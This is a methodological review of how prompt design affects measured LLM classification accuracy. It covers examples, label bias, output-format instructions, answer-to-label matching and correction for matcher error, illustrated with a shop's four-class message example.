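When the prompt added examples to the category names, macro-F1 rose by 0.18 for both Llama and Mistral and stayed around 0.7 for GPT-4o. Descriptions produced most of the same gain in accuracy for Mistral, but for Llama the gain required examples. Part of the benefit came from more answers being usable, since examples removed almost four fifths of the cases in which Mistral gave no usable category.

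GPT-4o's overall scores stayed steady, but it improved on some categories and got worse on others. Given only the category names, it confused "recruitment" with "recruiter" in 26 of 71 recruitment answers. With examples it made this mistake only 3 times, and it did equally well with descriptions. But recall for "no reason", the category that includes "don't know", fell from 37% to 14% when the prompt included examples.

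The 22 example answers stayed in the scored data, which can directly raise accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The effect may be larger if other respondents gave short answers identical to the examples.

Examples seem to help most when the class names don't reveal the rule. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) tested a specialized scheme for scoring the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Three models had F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.62 without examples and 0.78 to 0.82 with them. By contrast, in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), the classes were "for", "against" and "no argument", and one example of each usually didn't improve results. Examples can still help when the names are familiar, as they did for GPT 5.4 on promises.

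### Examples without labels

Removing the labels shows whether the example texts help by themselves. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) classified social media posts and search results as benign or as promoting something illicit, such as drugs or gambling. With 32 labeled examples, Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 8% of the benign texts. With 32 unlabeled examples, it flagged 42%, and its F1 was lower than with no examples. The unlabeled texts apparently made the model look for illicit promotion without showing it how to tell promotion from benign text.

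Wu and colleagues then kept the labels but changed their wording. With fewer than 16 examples, "illicit" and "benign" worked much better than the same words swapped or arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1. With 32 or more examples, all the versions did about equally well, so the model must have been learning the rule from the examples. When the task had 13 classes, meaningful names worked better than symbols at every number of examples tested. A model given only one example would therefore probably still depend heavily on what the class names mean.

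The examples didn't have to cover every kind of illicit text. Leaving out all examples of one category, such as weapons, lowered performance by less than 6% for more than half of the 12 categories. That is encouraging for broad classes, but it doesn't mean a model can name a specific class it has never seen.

### Bias towards the classes shown

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues described two biases in 2021: majority-label bias, which favors the most common label among the examples, and recency bias, which favors the label closest to the end of the prompt. When a prompt contains only one example, that example's label is both the most common and the closest to the end, so both biases would favor it.

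*BiasICL* (2025) notes that newer models may be less susceptible to majority-label bias. Both that bias and recency bias persist, however. Wu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B flagged many more benign texts when the illicit examples came last. In Liu's animal test, eight examples with the same wrong label reduced accuracy to zero. Omitting only the correct class from the examples also lowered the probability of the correct word, from 0.82 to 0.41 in the largest model and from 0.33 to 0.04 in the smallest.

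Those prompts had no instructions and no list, so their results overstate the risk for an ordinary chat prompt. In a related two-class test, putting the examples in a chat format reduced the loss from same-label examples to 18 percentage points for one instruction-trained model. A candidate list might reduce the bias further by naming the classes that the examples omit. The interaction between the list and the example could then be positive, because the list would make the example less harmful.

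Showing examples of every class doesn't guarantee balanced answers either. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked models to separate Turkish expressions like "give inspiration", where the verb has lost its literal meaning, from literal ones like "give a pen". Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B recognized none of the 49 nonliteral expressions. With one example of each class for each verb, it recognized 88% of them, but its accuracy on the literal uses of the same verbs fell from 96% to 29%. Overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.4%, below the 66.7% that always answering "literal" would score.

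The same examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's overall accuracy from 0.667 to 0.823 and Qwen 2.5 14B's from 0.633 to 0.816. Accuracy on the nonliteral expressions rose for all three models, so overall accuracy depended on how many literal expressions each model began to misclassify.

### Exactly one example

Karakaş and Şimşek call their prompt "one-shot", although it contains more than one example. True comparisons between no example and exactly one are scarce in the research of 2025 and 2026. Dwivedi and Soni provide one, using 200 news articles and a prompt that lists four classes. Macro-F1 was as follows:

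| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 |

Dwivedi and Soni suggest that Llama 3.1 8B could already distinguish the classes but needed an example to produce the right output format. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model's score fell back to 0.553 with eight examples. The other two Llama models could have scored lower because of a bias towards the class shown, but the paper doesn't say which class that was. The paper's account of parsing is also questionable, because the reply it gives as a parse failure contains the correct label, which the original parser, as printed, would have found. The large changes in score therefore need replication before they can support conclusions about particular models.

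*MELABenchv1* (2025), which tests models on Maltese language tasks, found smaller, mixed effects. One example consistently helped models generate text but slightly lowered the average score on three classification tasks.

A more informative design varies the label of the single example. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) did this in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* with five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The prompt listed the classes, and the researchers took the most probable listed label as the answer, so the example couldn't help by preventing parse failures.

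The example's label made a statistically significant difference on at least one of three datasets for every model except Mistral-7B. Examples labeled entailment usually worked best. When F1 was averaged over ten sets of examples, a single example gave the best score in 4 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, and several examples did in the other 11. Prompting without examples was never best, though the researchers tried only one such prompt and many with examples.

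Dikaios and colleagues also measured the share of answers that would have to change class for the predicted class sizes to match the true ones. For Llama 3.2 3B on a dataset with three equal classes, this share rose from 0.26 without an example to 0.61 with one labeled "neutral", which means that about 94% of the answers fell into a single class. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose much less, from 0.01 to 0.12. On a different dataset, a single entailment example lowered the share for Phi-4-mini from 0.36 to 0.18.

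## Instructions about the form of the output

Closed-set prompts often include instructions about the form of the output as well as the task and the list of classes. To make replies easy to parse, the researcher may add "answer with the label only", ask for JSON (a text format with named fields that software can read) or request a probability for every class. Open-ended prompts for the same task often lack these instructions, which can change accuracy by more than 10 points even when the classes stay the same. A researcher comparing the two formats would then wrongly attribute that change to the list of classes.

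### Nine kinds of tissue

*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) measured such an effect in MedGemma-27b, a Google medical model that accepts images. The model sorted small patches of microscope images of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as mucus, smooth muscle and cancer. The main set held 10,004 patches, and another 7,180 came from a different clinical center. Both prompts listed and described the classes. One asked for the three most likely classes in order, with probabilities, and the other for a probability for all nine. The class with the highest probability counted as the answer.

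On the patches where both prompts produced a usable reply, asking for nine probabilities instead of the top three lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on the main set and 13.4 points at the other center. Over all usable replies to each prompt, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 22.2% on the main set and from 42.2% to 27.2% at the other center. Uniform guessing would score 11.1%.

The prompts also differed in their last sentence. The top-three prompt only told the model to respond in exactly the given format, while the nine-probability prompt forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Either the longer answer or the ban could have caused the drop. Sinhal and colleagues therefore wrote a third prompt, which asks for nine probabilities but ends like the top-three prompt. Comparing it with the original nine-probability prompt isolates the ban, and comparing it with the top-three prompt isolates the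 number of classes requested. They ran it on 1,800 patches from each set, 200 per class:

| Prompt | Accuracy, main set | Accuracy, other center | Usable replies | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three, no ban | 38.7% | 39.5% | 99% | 37 |
| Nine probabilities, no ban | 38.2% | 39.9% | 86% | about 475 |
| Nine probabilities, ban | 17.8% | 19.6% | 93–95% | 86 |

On patches with usable replies to both prompts, removing the ban raised accuracy by 18.8 and 19.1 points. With no ban in either prompt, the number of classes requested made no detectable difference. Under the ban, the model gave about 80% of the patches the same label and never used two of the nine classes. When the classes are equal in size, the habit baseline is 11.1% for any mix of answers, so the model retained little of its ability to classify.

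It is still unclear which part of the ban lowers accuracy. Sinhal and colleagues suspect the ban on reasoning, because the model wrote several hundred tokens when it was free to. But the top-three replies on these patches were just as accurate, and none was longer than 43 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. A lack of reasoning therefore can't be enough by itself to lower accuracy. The model may need to choose a class before it writes nine numbers, and the ban may stop it from doing so. In that case, the number of classes requested could matter after all, but only when the prompt forbids reasoning. A top-three prompt with the same class descriptions and a ban on reasoning would test this.

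Sinhal and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their planned tests in advance. The plan for the third prompt included the comparison with and without the ban. But the original 14.8-point drop was an exploratory finding, because the main preregistered tests concerned the model's confidence scores.

The size of the effect may be specific to MedGemma. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 lost between 2 and 5 points when the prompt changed from asking for the top three to asking for nine probabilities with the ban. MedGemma lost more than 20 points on the same patches. It was the only one of the four with medical training, but one such model isn't enough to establish that this training is the cause. All the models ran through a single university service, and only MedGemma received the third prompt.

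### Nine zeros

A reply with nine probabilities was usable if it named every class once and the probabilities added up to one, within 0.02. A top-three reply had to name three different listed classes, with probabilities adding up to no more than 1.02. On the full sets, 7.6% and 7.7% of the nine-probability replies failed, compared with 0.8% and 0.4% of the top-three replies. Excluding the failed replies did not create the gap, which grew to 17.3 and 16.9 points when Sinhal and colleagues counted every unusable reply as an error. Under the same rule, the top-three prompt was also about 5 points ahead of the nine-probability prompt without the ban, which more often produced an unusable reply.

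When the prompt asked for a probability for each of the nine classes, at least 94% of the failed replies gave every class a probability of zero. This happened mostly with fat tissue and empty background, the two classes with the least texture. On the main set, this prompt failed on 46% of the fat patches.

To see what triggered the zeros, Sinhal and colleagues replaced every patch with a plain gray image. The nine-probability prompt with the ban produced nine zeros on all 1,800 calls. The top-three prompt almost always produced 0.70 for background, 0.20 for fat and 0.10 for debris, a sensible guess for an empty slide. Without the ban, the nine-probability prompt never produced nine zeros. (The 1,800 requests were identical and the randomness setting was zero, so each rate describes little more than one reply, except for the prompt without the ban, whose replies varied.)

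Random noise contains no more information about tissue than a gray image does, yet the prompt with the ban produced confident probabilities on nearly every call with noise. The zeros therefore required both a featureless image and the ban. Both original prompts had 11.1% accuracy on noise, the same score as giving one answer every time.

### Why a JSON format can help

On another medical task, a stricter output format improved accuracy. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models patient profiles with a list of 49 diseases and asked for the diagnosis in plain text or in JSON. All five did better with JSON, by 11 to 30 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 41.6% to 60.3%. JSON changed accuracy by less than 3 points when the models sorted financial texts by topic. It lowered accuracy for four of the five models when they sorted stereotypes into four types, with a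 26-point drop for Llama 3 8B.

Sinhal and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result to the number of classes in the answer, but their third prompt is evidence against that. The tissue prompt's ban explains the contrast better. The JSON format for the disease task had one field for reasoning and another for the answer, so it invited both things the tissue prompt forbade. It is unclear why JSON beat plain text, which also left room for reasoning. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON narrows the possible answers, but the fields didn't restrict the diagnosis to the listed diseases, and the list was in both prompts.

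The order of the fields matters too. In one of the study's puzzles, the model has to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% in plain text, 25.2% when asked for JSON, and 1.8% with the provider's JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON. In that mode it always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer, and the result was much the same as if reasoning had been banned.

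JSON mode is a form of constrained decoding, and most experiments change the constraint and the request for a format together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested them separately on mathematics, science and logic questions. They used six open models and four output formats, which gave 72 combinations of model, task and format. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them. The request alone was enough to cause the change in 36 of these, and the other 3 changed only under the constraint. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared when the models first answered freely and then converted the answer in a second call. Three of the four commercial models, all recent, lost almost no accuracy from the request.

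The constraint can still be the larger problem for a particular model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3 points but that of Qwen3-8B by only 1.2. The constraint usually matters little for classification with short labels. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), the constraint changed the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B by at most 0.05 points on any of five datasets, although Llama 3.2 1B lost 9.9 points on a dataset with 77 classes.

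Most of these results are compatible if an output format lowers accuracy mainly by displacing the model's reasoning or its choice of an answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) had six Qwen models reason freely before writing the answer in plain text or JSON, and all six did at least as well with JSON. By contrast, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) forced GPT-4o-mini to submit answers to hard mathematics problems through a function call, a fixed form for passing data to software. The model wrote no reasoning before answering, and its accuracy fell to 10%.

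Reasoning usually helps classification less than mathematics, but it can still help. In *GTA* (2025), turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode raised accuracy on four text-classification datasets by 2 to 10 points. Asking for a confidence score seems harmless as long as the model still gives an answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding this request to the prompt did not change accuracy on eight tasks.

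The stereotype results don't fit this explanation, because that JSON format had a reasoning field too. Parse failures in 10% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies could account for most of its 12-point loss. Llama 3 8B had such failures in under 2% of its replies, so its much larger loss must have another cause.

### An instruction that reverses the comparison

The same instruction can affect closed-set and open-ended answers differently. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested 15 existing models on medical exam questions, both as multiple choice and rewritten as open-ended questions. They ran each version with a plain prompt and with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A language model judged the open-ended answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models:

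| Model | Multiple choice, plain | Open-ended, plain | Multiple choice, reasoning | Open-ended, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2 | 46.1 | 35.4 | 44.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.0 | 47.6 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 43.2 | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 9 points higher on multiple choice than on open-ended questions with the plain prompt, but 9 points lower with the reasoning prompt. Asking for reasoning lowered MedGemma's multiple-choice score by 16 points, although MedGemma had done much better on the tissue patches when it was free to reason.

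Unreadable replies may explain part of this. Reasoning is unlikely to have made Gemini so much worse at medicine on multiple choice while hardly affecting it on open-ended questions. Qwen's 13.4% is also suspiciously low for multiple choice. Taveekitworachai and colleagues don't separate lost knowledge from unreadable replies in these figures. They also dropped questions that couldn't be rewritten, so the two versions don't cover exactly the same items.

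### Matching the two prompts

If the shop's closed-set prompt says "answer with the label only" and its open-ended prompt doesn't, the difference in accuracy combines the effect of the list of labels with the effect of that sentence. Subtracting the sentence's effect as measured in one format wouldn't help, because the effect may differ in the other. The sentence has to be in both prompts or in neither. If the shop wants a result that doesn't depend on this choice, it needs four prompts, each format with and without the sentence.

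The only lines that should differ are the list, any class definitions and the words that refer to them. All other instructions should match, including whether the model may reason, where it puts the answer, how many answers it gives and whether it adds a probability. In JSON, the field names should match as well, since *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) raises the possibility that models treat their wording as an instruction. A suitable pair for the shop would be:

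- Open-ended: "Say what the message is about. You may reason first. End with a line that begins 'Class:' and gives one class name."
- Closed-set: the same text, followed by "Choose the class from Billing, Delivery, Account, Fraud."

Sinhal and colleagues first described their two prompts as differing only in the requested format, but they later recommend comparing the prompts line by line and accounting for every difference. They seem to have missed another case. They report that removing the class descriptions from the top-three prompt lowered accuracy from 38.7% to 20.8%, but the version without descriptions also forbade commentary and reasoning, so the 18-point drop can't be attributed to removing the descriptions alone.

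A token limit can be unfair even if it is the same for both prompts. Sinhal and colleagues first set a limit of 256 tokens. Without the ban, replies to the nine-probability prompt hit this limit on about nine patches in ten, usually before the model reached the numbers, and only 10% to 13% were usable. With 1,024 tokens, 86% were usable. When the prompt included the ban, the model wrote the same short replies under both limits. The limit should therefore be high enough for the wordier format, and researchers should report how many replies reached it. Models that reason before they answer need particular care. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traces an implausible early score of 0.272 for Qwen to reasoning that the limit had cut off.

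The parser can make an even larger difference. Tam and colleagues scored Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to school mathematics problems at 25.8% when a fixed search pattern extracted them and 69.3% when a language model did. Searching the whole reply for class names is especially risky in the closed-set format, because the model may mention several listed classes while reasoning. In the tissue study, this kind of search returned a different label from the one the model stated in about 2% of replies, mostly "debris" when the model had answered "background".

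Taking the answer from the same marked line in both formats avoids this problem. The researcher can then apply one label mapping to both sets of answers and count unusable replies as errors in both. A constraint that only enforces the JSON structure can apply to both formats, but one that limits answers to the listed labels works only in the closed-set format.

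## Turning free answers into labels

How answers are mapped to labels can change measured open-ended accuracy by more than 10 points, even when the answers stay the same. So far, the shop's model has an open-ended accuracy of 0.60 under exact matching, which counts all 30 out-of-list answers as errors, although some may have been right.

Consider five replies to the message "You charged my card twice for one order", which the shop files under Billing. "Payments" is a synonym for the class name. "Customer complaint" is broader than the class, and "Duplicate charge" is narrower. "Billing or Fraud" names two classes at once. "Checkout bug" may be a correct explanation of what happened, but the shop has no such class. The table shows what five common methods would probably make of these replies:

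| Method | Payments | Customer complaint | Duplicate charge | Billing or Fraud | Checkout bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | no match | no match | no match | no match | no match |
| Containment | no match | no match | no match | both classes | no match |
| Alias table | Billing | no match | Billing, if the table has it | no match | no match |
| Nearest class name | Billing | one of the four | Billing or Fraud | Billing or Fraud | one of the four |
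| Language model | Billing | depends on its prompt | Billing | depends on its prompt | depends on its prompt |

### Exact strings

Exact matching almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some correct ones, even when the prompt lists the classes. *Zero-MELO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked two models to name the small gestures people make in video clips by copying five labels per clip, exactly as written, from a list in the prompt.

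On one dataset, GPT-4o mini gave at least one label that was not on the list for 0.8% of clips, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 6.2%. On another, the figures were 7.9% and 3.5%. The share of individual labels that failed can't be higher than these figures and is probably much lower, because a clip was counted if even one of its five labels was not on the list. Many of the failed labels were near misses, such as "Touchng jaw", or "Holding back arms" for "Hold back arms". A spelling check would fix the first, but matching "Touching forehead" to "Touching or scratching forehead" needs a looser rule.

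### Containment and word overlap

Containment accepts a reply if the class name appears anywhere in it, so "This message is about billing" counts as Billing. It also wrongly accepts "This is not about billing". Some versions work in both directions and also accept a reply that forms part of the class name. Both kinds still reject synonyms of the class name.

Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026), in *IRC-Bench*, scored the same answers with four rules of increasing leniency. Their benchmark consists of short first-person memories from which they removed the name of a person, place, event or other entity, and the model has to supply the name. Each rule also accepts everything that the stricter ones accept. The last rule divides the number of words that the two names share by the number of different words in both, and requires at least one half. The table gives accuracy in percent on 4,633 test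 items:

| Rule | A reply it accepts | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | "New York City" for "New York City" | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Alias | "NYC" for "New York City" | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| Containment | "Pearl Harbor" for "Attack on Pearl Harbor" | 47.9 | 38.9 |
| Word overlap | "New York State" for "New York City" | 51.6 | 41.1 |

The last example is invented, but it follows from the rule because the two names share two of their four distinct words. Containment can similarly match "World War I" to "World War II", because the first string is part of the second. Aperstein and colleagues report no hand check of the 12.7 points that Llama gained from the looser rules, so it is unclear how many of those answers were right. The true accuracy could also be above 51.6%, since a correct name that shares no words with the reference is still marked wrong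 unless it is a registered alias.

The choice of rule also affects the comparison between models. Llama's lead over GPT-4o is 7 points with exact matching, 10 with word overlap and 2.5 with aliases. However, GPT-4o's alias and containment scores are identical, while containment added more than 6 points for Llama. That looks like a reporting error, so the alias comparison is not safe to rely on.

### Alias tables

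An alias table lists the other names accepted for each class. Anyone can inspect it and reproduce its results, but it misses any name its author didn't think of. *IRC-Bench* takes its aliases from Wikidata, a public database, which has an alias for only 51% of the benchmark's entities.

False matches come from entries that are too broad. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 300 short scenes and asked which of eight listed emotions the speaker felt. Of the 2,100 answers, 46 (2.2%) were not on the list, including 7.7% of GPT-5-mini's. The researchers used a table of 19 entries to map 44 of these to listed emotions and counted the other two, which were garbled, as errors.

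Some entries are uncontroversial, such as "frustration" for anger, but others are debatable. The most frequent out-of-list answer was "sarcasm", which the table maps to disgust, although sarcasm is a way of speaking and not an emotion. The table also maps "concern" to trust. These choices matter little here, because 44 answers can change average accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. Replies with no readable label were a bigger problem, at 11.6% on average, and Chun and colleagues counted them as errors. In an open-ended test, where a table may determine the labels for a large share of the answers, its author should write it without seeing the correct labels. Otherwise, the author could easily choose the mapping that raises the score.

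### The nearest class name

A text encoder can assign the reply to the class name with the most similar embedding, as the encoder's lists of numbers are called. *BlueGlass* (2025), a framework for testing AI safety, writes the rule as

label = the class c with the largest value of e(reply) · e(c)

where e is the encoder and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This method handles many synonyms that nobody listed in advance. It also assigns a class to every reply, including "I don't know", unless the researcher sets a minimum similarity. A reply such as "Checkout bug" then counts as right or wrong depending on which of four unsuitable names happens to be closest. The encoder matters too: on ImageNet, the choice of encoder and the way of embedding the class names moved Qwen3-VL's open-ended accuracy by 11 points.

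A wrong answer can also be close in meaning to the right one. "Refund refused" and "Refund granted" are close because they concern the same subject. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 7,800 answers to exam questions into eight kinds, from exact matches to contradictions, and measured how often a metric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, did so 56% of the time, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, did so 52% of the time.

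Their own metric tests whether each answer logically implies the other, and it reached 78%. It still had trouble when an answer added something to the correct one, ranking answers with true additions above those with false additions only about 69% of the time. A label like "Billing or Fraud" presents the same problem in a shorter form. Class names are simpler than exam answers, so embeddings may do better on them than these figures suggest.

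### A language model as matcher

A language model can check whether the reply matches the correct answer. It needs no table of abbreviations to match "the FBI" with "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Its typical error is accepting replies that don't match. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) describes its own model matcher as lenient, with a high rate of false positives. Such errors concentrate in the difficult cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), model matchers were right on about 96% of all answers but on only 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones.

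The matcher's prompt determines whether broader and narrower answers count as correct. *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a prompt that accepts synonyms and narrower terms, so "painter" is correct when the reference answer is "artist", but "artist" should fail when the reference is "painter". However, one of the prompt's examples accepts "lawyer" for "judge", although a lawyer is not a kind of judge. A matcher that learned from this example would accept answers that the written rule excludes.

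Showing the matcher the correct answer causes two further problems. First, a model can gain by hedging, because "Billing or Fraud" can pass as Billing when the correct class is Billing and as Fraud when it is Fraud. Second, a verdict of "wrong" doesn't identify the reply's class, so the reply can't be added to any class's predicted count, which is needed to calculate F1. For macro-F1, the matcher should therefore see the reply and the four class names but not the correct one, and it should be able to answer "none of these" or "more than one".

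### Thirteen image models, four metrics

In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025), Conti, Mancini and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same answers. They showed 13 multimodal models images from ten datasets and asked, "What type of object is in this image?" Two datasets contain ordinary objects and places, three contain textures, human actions and satellite images, and three contain flowers, food and pets. The last two have the most detailed labels, which give the make, model and year of cars and the model of aircraft.

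Four metrics scored the replies:

- Text inclusion checks whether the class name appears in the reply.
- Llama inclusion asks Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, whether the reply fits the class name.
- Semantic similarity compares the embeddings of the whole reply and the class name.
- Concept similarity splits the reply into parts and keeps the part most similar to the class name.

The first two give the percentage of replies accepted. The other two give an average similarity, multiplied by 100 here, so their scores are not percentages of right answers.

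On ordinary objects and places, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 46.4 by text inclusion and 78.7 by Llama inclusion. Text inclusion rejects "sofa" for "couch" and "labrador" for "labrador dog", but accepts "trash can" for "can". On cars and aircraft, the metrics disagree even about which models are good:

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
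| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 49.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision 7B ranks first of the 13 models by Llama inclusion and last by concept similarity. InternVL2 8B ranks last by Llama inclusion and second by each of the other three metrics. This is probably because Llama accepts general answers. For a picture of caprese salad, it accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce", while concept similarity rated "creamy sauce" closer to the right name than "food". A model that answered "car" to every picture of a car could score very well by Llama inclusion and zero by text inclusion. Neither score would measure how often the model could pick the right make and year from a list.

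A reply can also describe the picture correctly without matching its label. Conti and colleagues ran an image-tagging program on the pictures and found that, depending on the model, 30% to 60% of the replies marked wrong matched something else in the image. The tagging program also makes mistakes, but the range suggests that many of these errors come from giving each picture only one label, which no method of comparing replies with that label can fix.

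### Right but too general

A two-way verdict of right or wrong has no good place for "dog" when the label is "samoyed". Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, therefore had a language model sort replies into six grades: wrong, no answer, generic, less specific, specific and more specific. "Dog" for "samoyed" is generic, while "warbler" for "golden-winged warbler" is only less specific, because it names a closely related parent class. They calculate two scores from the grades:

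- correctness = share of replies that are not wrong
- specificity = average points of the replies that are not wrong / 4

A reply earns 1 point for no answer, 2 for generic, 3 for less specific and 4 for specific or more specific. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are wrong, 60 are generic and 20 are specific. Correctness is 0.80 and specificity is (60 × 2 + 20 × 4) / (80 × 4) = 0.625. A rule that accepts only specific replies would give the same model an accuracy of 0.20. (Refusals count as correct under this definition, so a model that never answered would have a correctness of 1.)

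On the car and aircraft datasets, almost 75% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies were generic. Angheben and colleagues took 64 replies per image and kept the best one, which raised both scores considerably. They conclude that the model has often learned the specific name but doesn't give it. That is plausible, but choosing the best reply requires the correct label, and with 64 attempts, some correct replies may be lucky guesses.

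When Conti and colleagues asked for more detail by adding "Be specific" to the prompt, the share of wrong replies rose. Naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", worked better, and an average of 12.5% of the generic replies became specific.

Partial credit is another option if the classes form a tree. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses hierarchical precision, which falls when a reply leaves the correct path through the tree, and hierarchical recall, which falls when the reply stops too early. If the correct path is animal, dog, pug, the reply "dog" has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.80. The reply "beagle" has a precision and recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.67. The general answer scores higher than the specific mistake, which suits only some uses. The scores also depend on how many levels the tree has.

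A flat scheme like the shop's can use a simpler rule that accepts a broader answer only if it fits exactly one class on the list. "Dog" is accepted if the scheme has only one class of dog. "Customer complaint" fits all four of the shop's classes, so it counts as an error even though it is true.

### Correcting for the matcher's errors

A matcher makes two kinds of error, and they push the score in opposite directions. Let A be the true accuracy, m the match rate (the share of right answers that the matcher accepts) and f the false-match rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Then

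measured accuracy = A × m + (1 − A) × f

Solving for A gives

A = (measured accuracy − f) / (m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers. The correction requires m to be larger than f, which means the matcher must do better than chance.

Data from Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, show how much the two rates vary. Four models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and the question was whether each recommended item existed in a catalog. The formula is the same, with the share of items that exist in place of accuracy. An annotator checked 201 recommendations and found 64.2% of them in the catalog. The table compares four matchers on the same items, with false-match rates calculated from the published precision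 and recall:

| Matcher | Match rate | False-match rate | Measured share in catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, ignoring accents | 49.6% | 2.8% | 32.8% |
| Shared words, ignoring extra words | 95.3% | 48.6% | 78.6% |
| Shared words, penalizing extra words | 62.0% | 4.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.6% | 11.1% | 60.2% |

The second matcher gives a perfect score whenever all the words of one title appear in the other, so a short catalog entry matches many longer titles. The third avoids this but misses alternative titles, such as "Se7en" for an entry that begins with "Seven". Claude's total is closest to the truth partly because the 8 items it wrongly accepted offset some of the 16 it missed. On toys, its measured share was only 1.3 points too low, but it misjudged 22% of the items. A matcher can therefore be good enough for measuring overall accuracy and still be unreliable for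 single answers. Errors that cancel in the total also may not cancel within each class, and F1 depends on the errors in each class.

The direction of the bias depends on the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a matcher with m = 0.9 and f = 0.3. This matcher overstates any true accuracy below 0.75 and understates any above it. It also multiplies the difference in accuracy between two models by m − f, so a true difference of 0.10 appears as 0.06.

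To estimate the two rates, a researcher draws a random sample of answers and has a person mark each one right or wrong without seeing the matcher's verdict. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the matcher accepts 57 of them, so m is 0.95. If it also accepts 8 of the 40 wrong answers, f is 0.20. Correcting a measured accuracy of 0.65 then gives (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. If the researcher instead samples 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers, estimating the rates correctly requires weighting each group by its share of all the answers.

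Small samples can make the correction useless. Ravikumar's sample included only three films that were not in the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates of nonexistent films were below zero. The correction also becomes unstable when m and f are close together, because it divides by their difference (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Lee and colleagues provide an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. They also suggest checking about ten right and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide how many more of each kind to check.

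The two rates depend on the set of answers as well as on the matcher. Reusing them for another model assumes that the matcher errs equally often on that model's answers. Reusing them for another format is riskier, because closed-set replies mostly repeat a class name and are easy to match, while open-ended replies contain the unusual wordings that cause errors. The researcher therefore needs a separate hand-checked sample for each format.

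### The shop's thirty answers

The shop can read all 30 out-of-list answers, so it doesn't need to estimate anything. Suppose a person reads them and finds eight that were right but used another name for the category. Five belonged to Fraud, with replies such as "Stolen card", and three belonged to Account, with replies such as "Login problem". The other 22 were wrong. Exact matching therefore accepted 120 of 128 right answers and no wrong ones, so m is 0.9375 and f is zero. The formula gives 0.60/0.9375 = 0.64, the same as counting 128 right answers out of 200.

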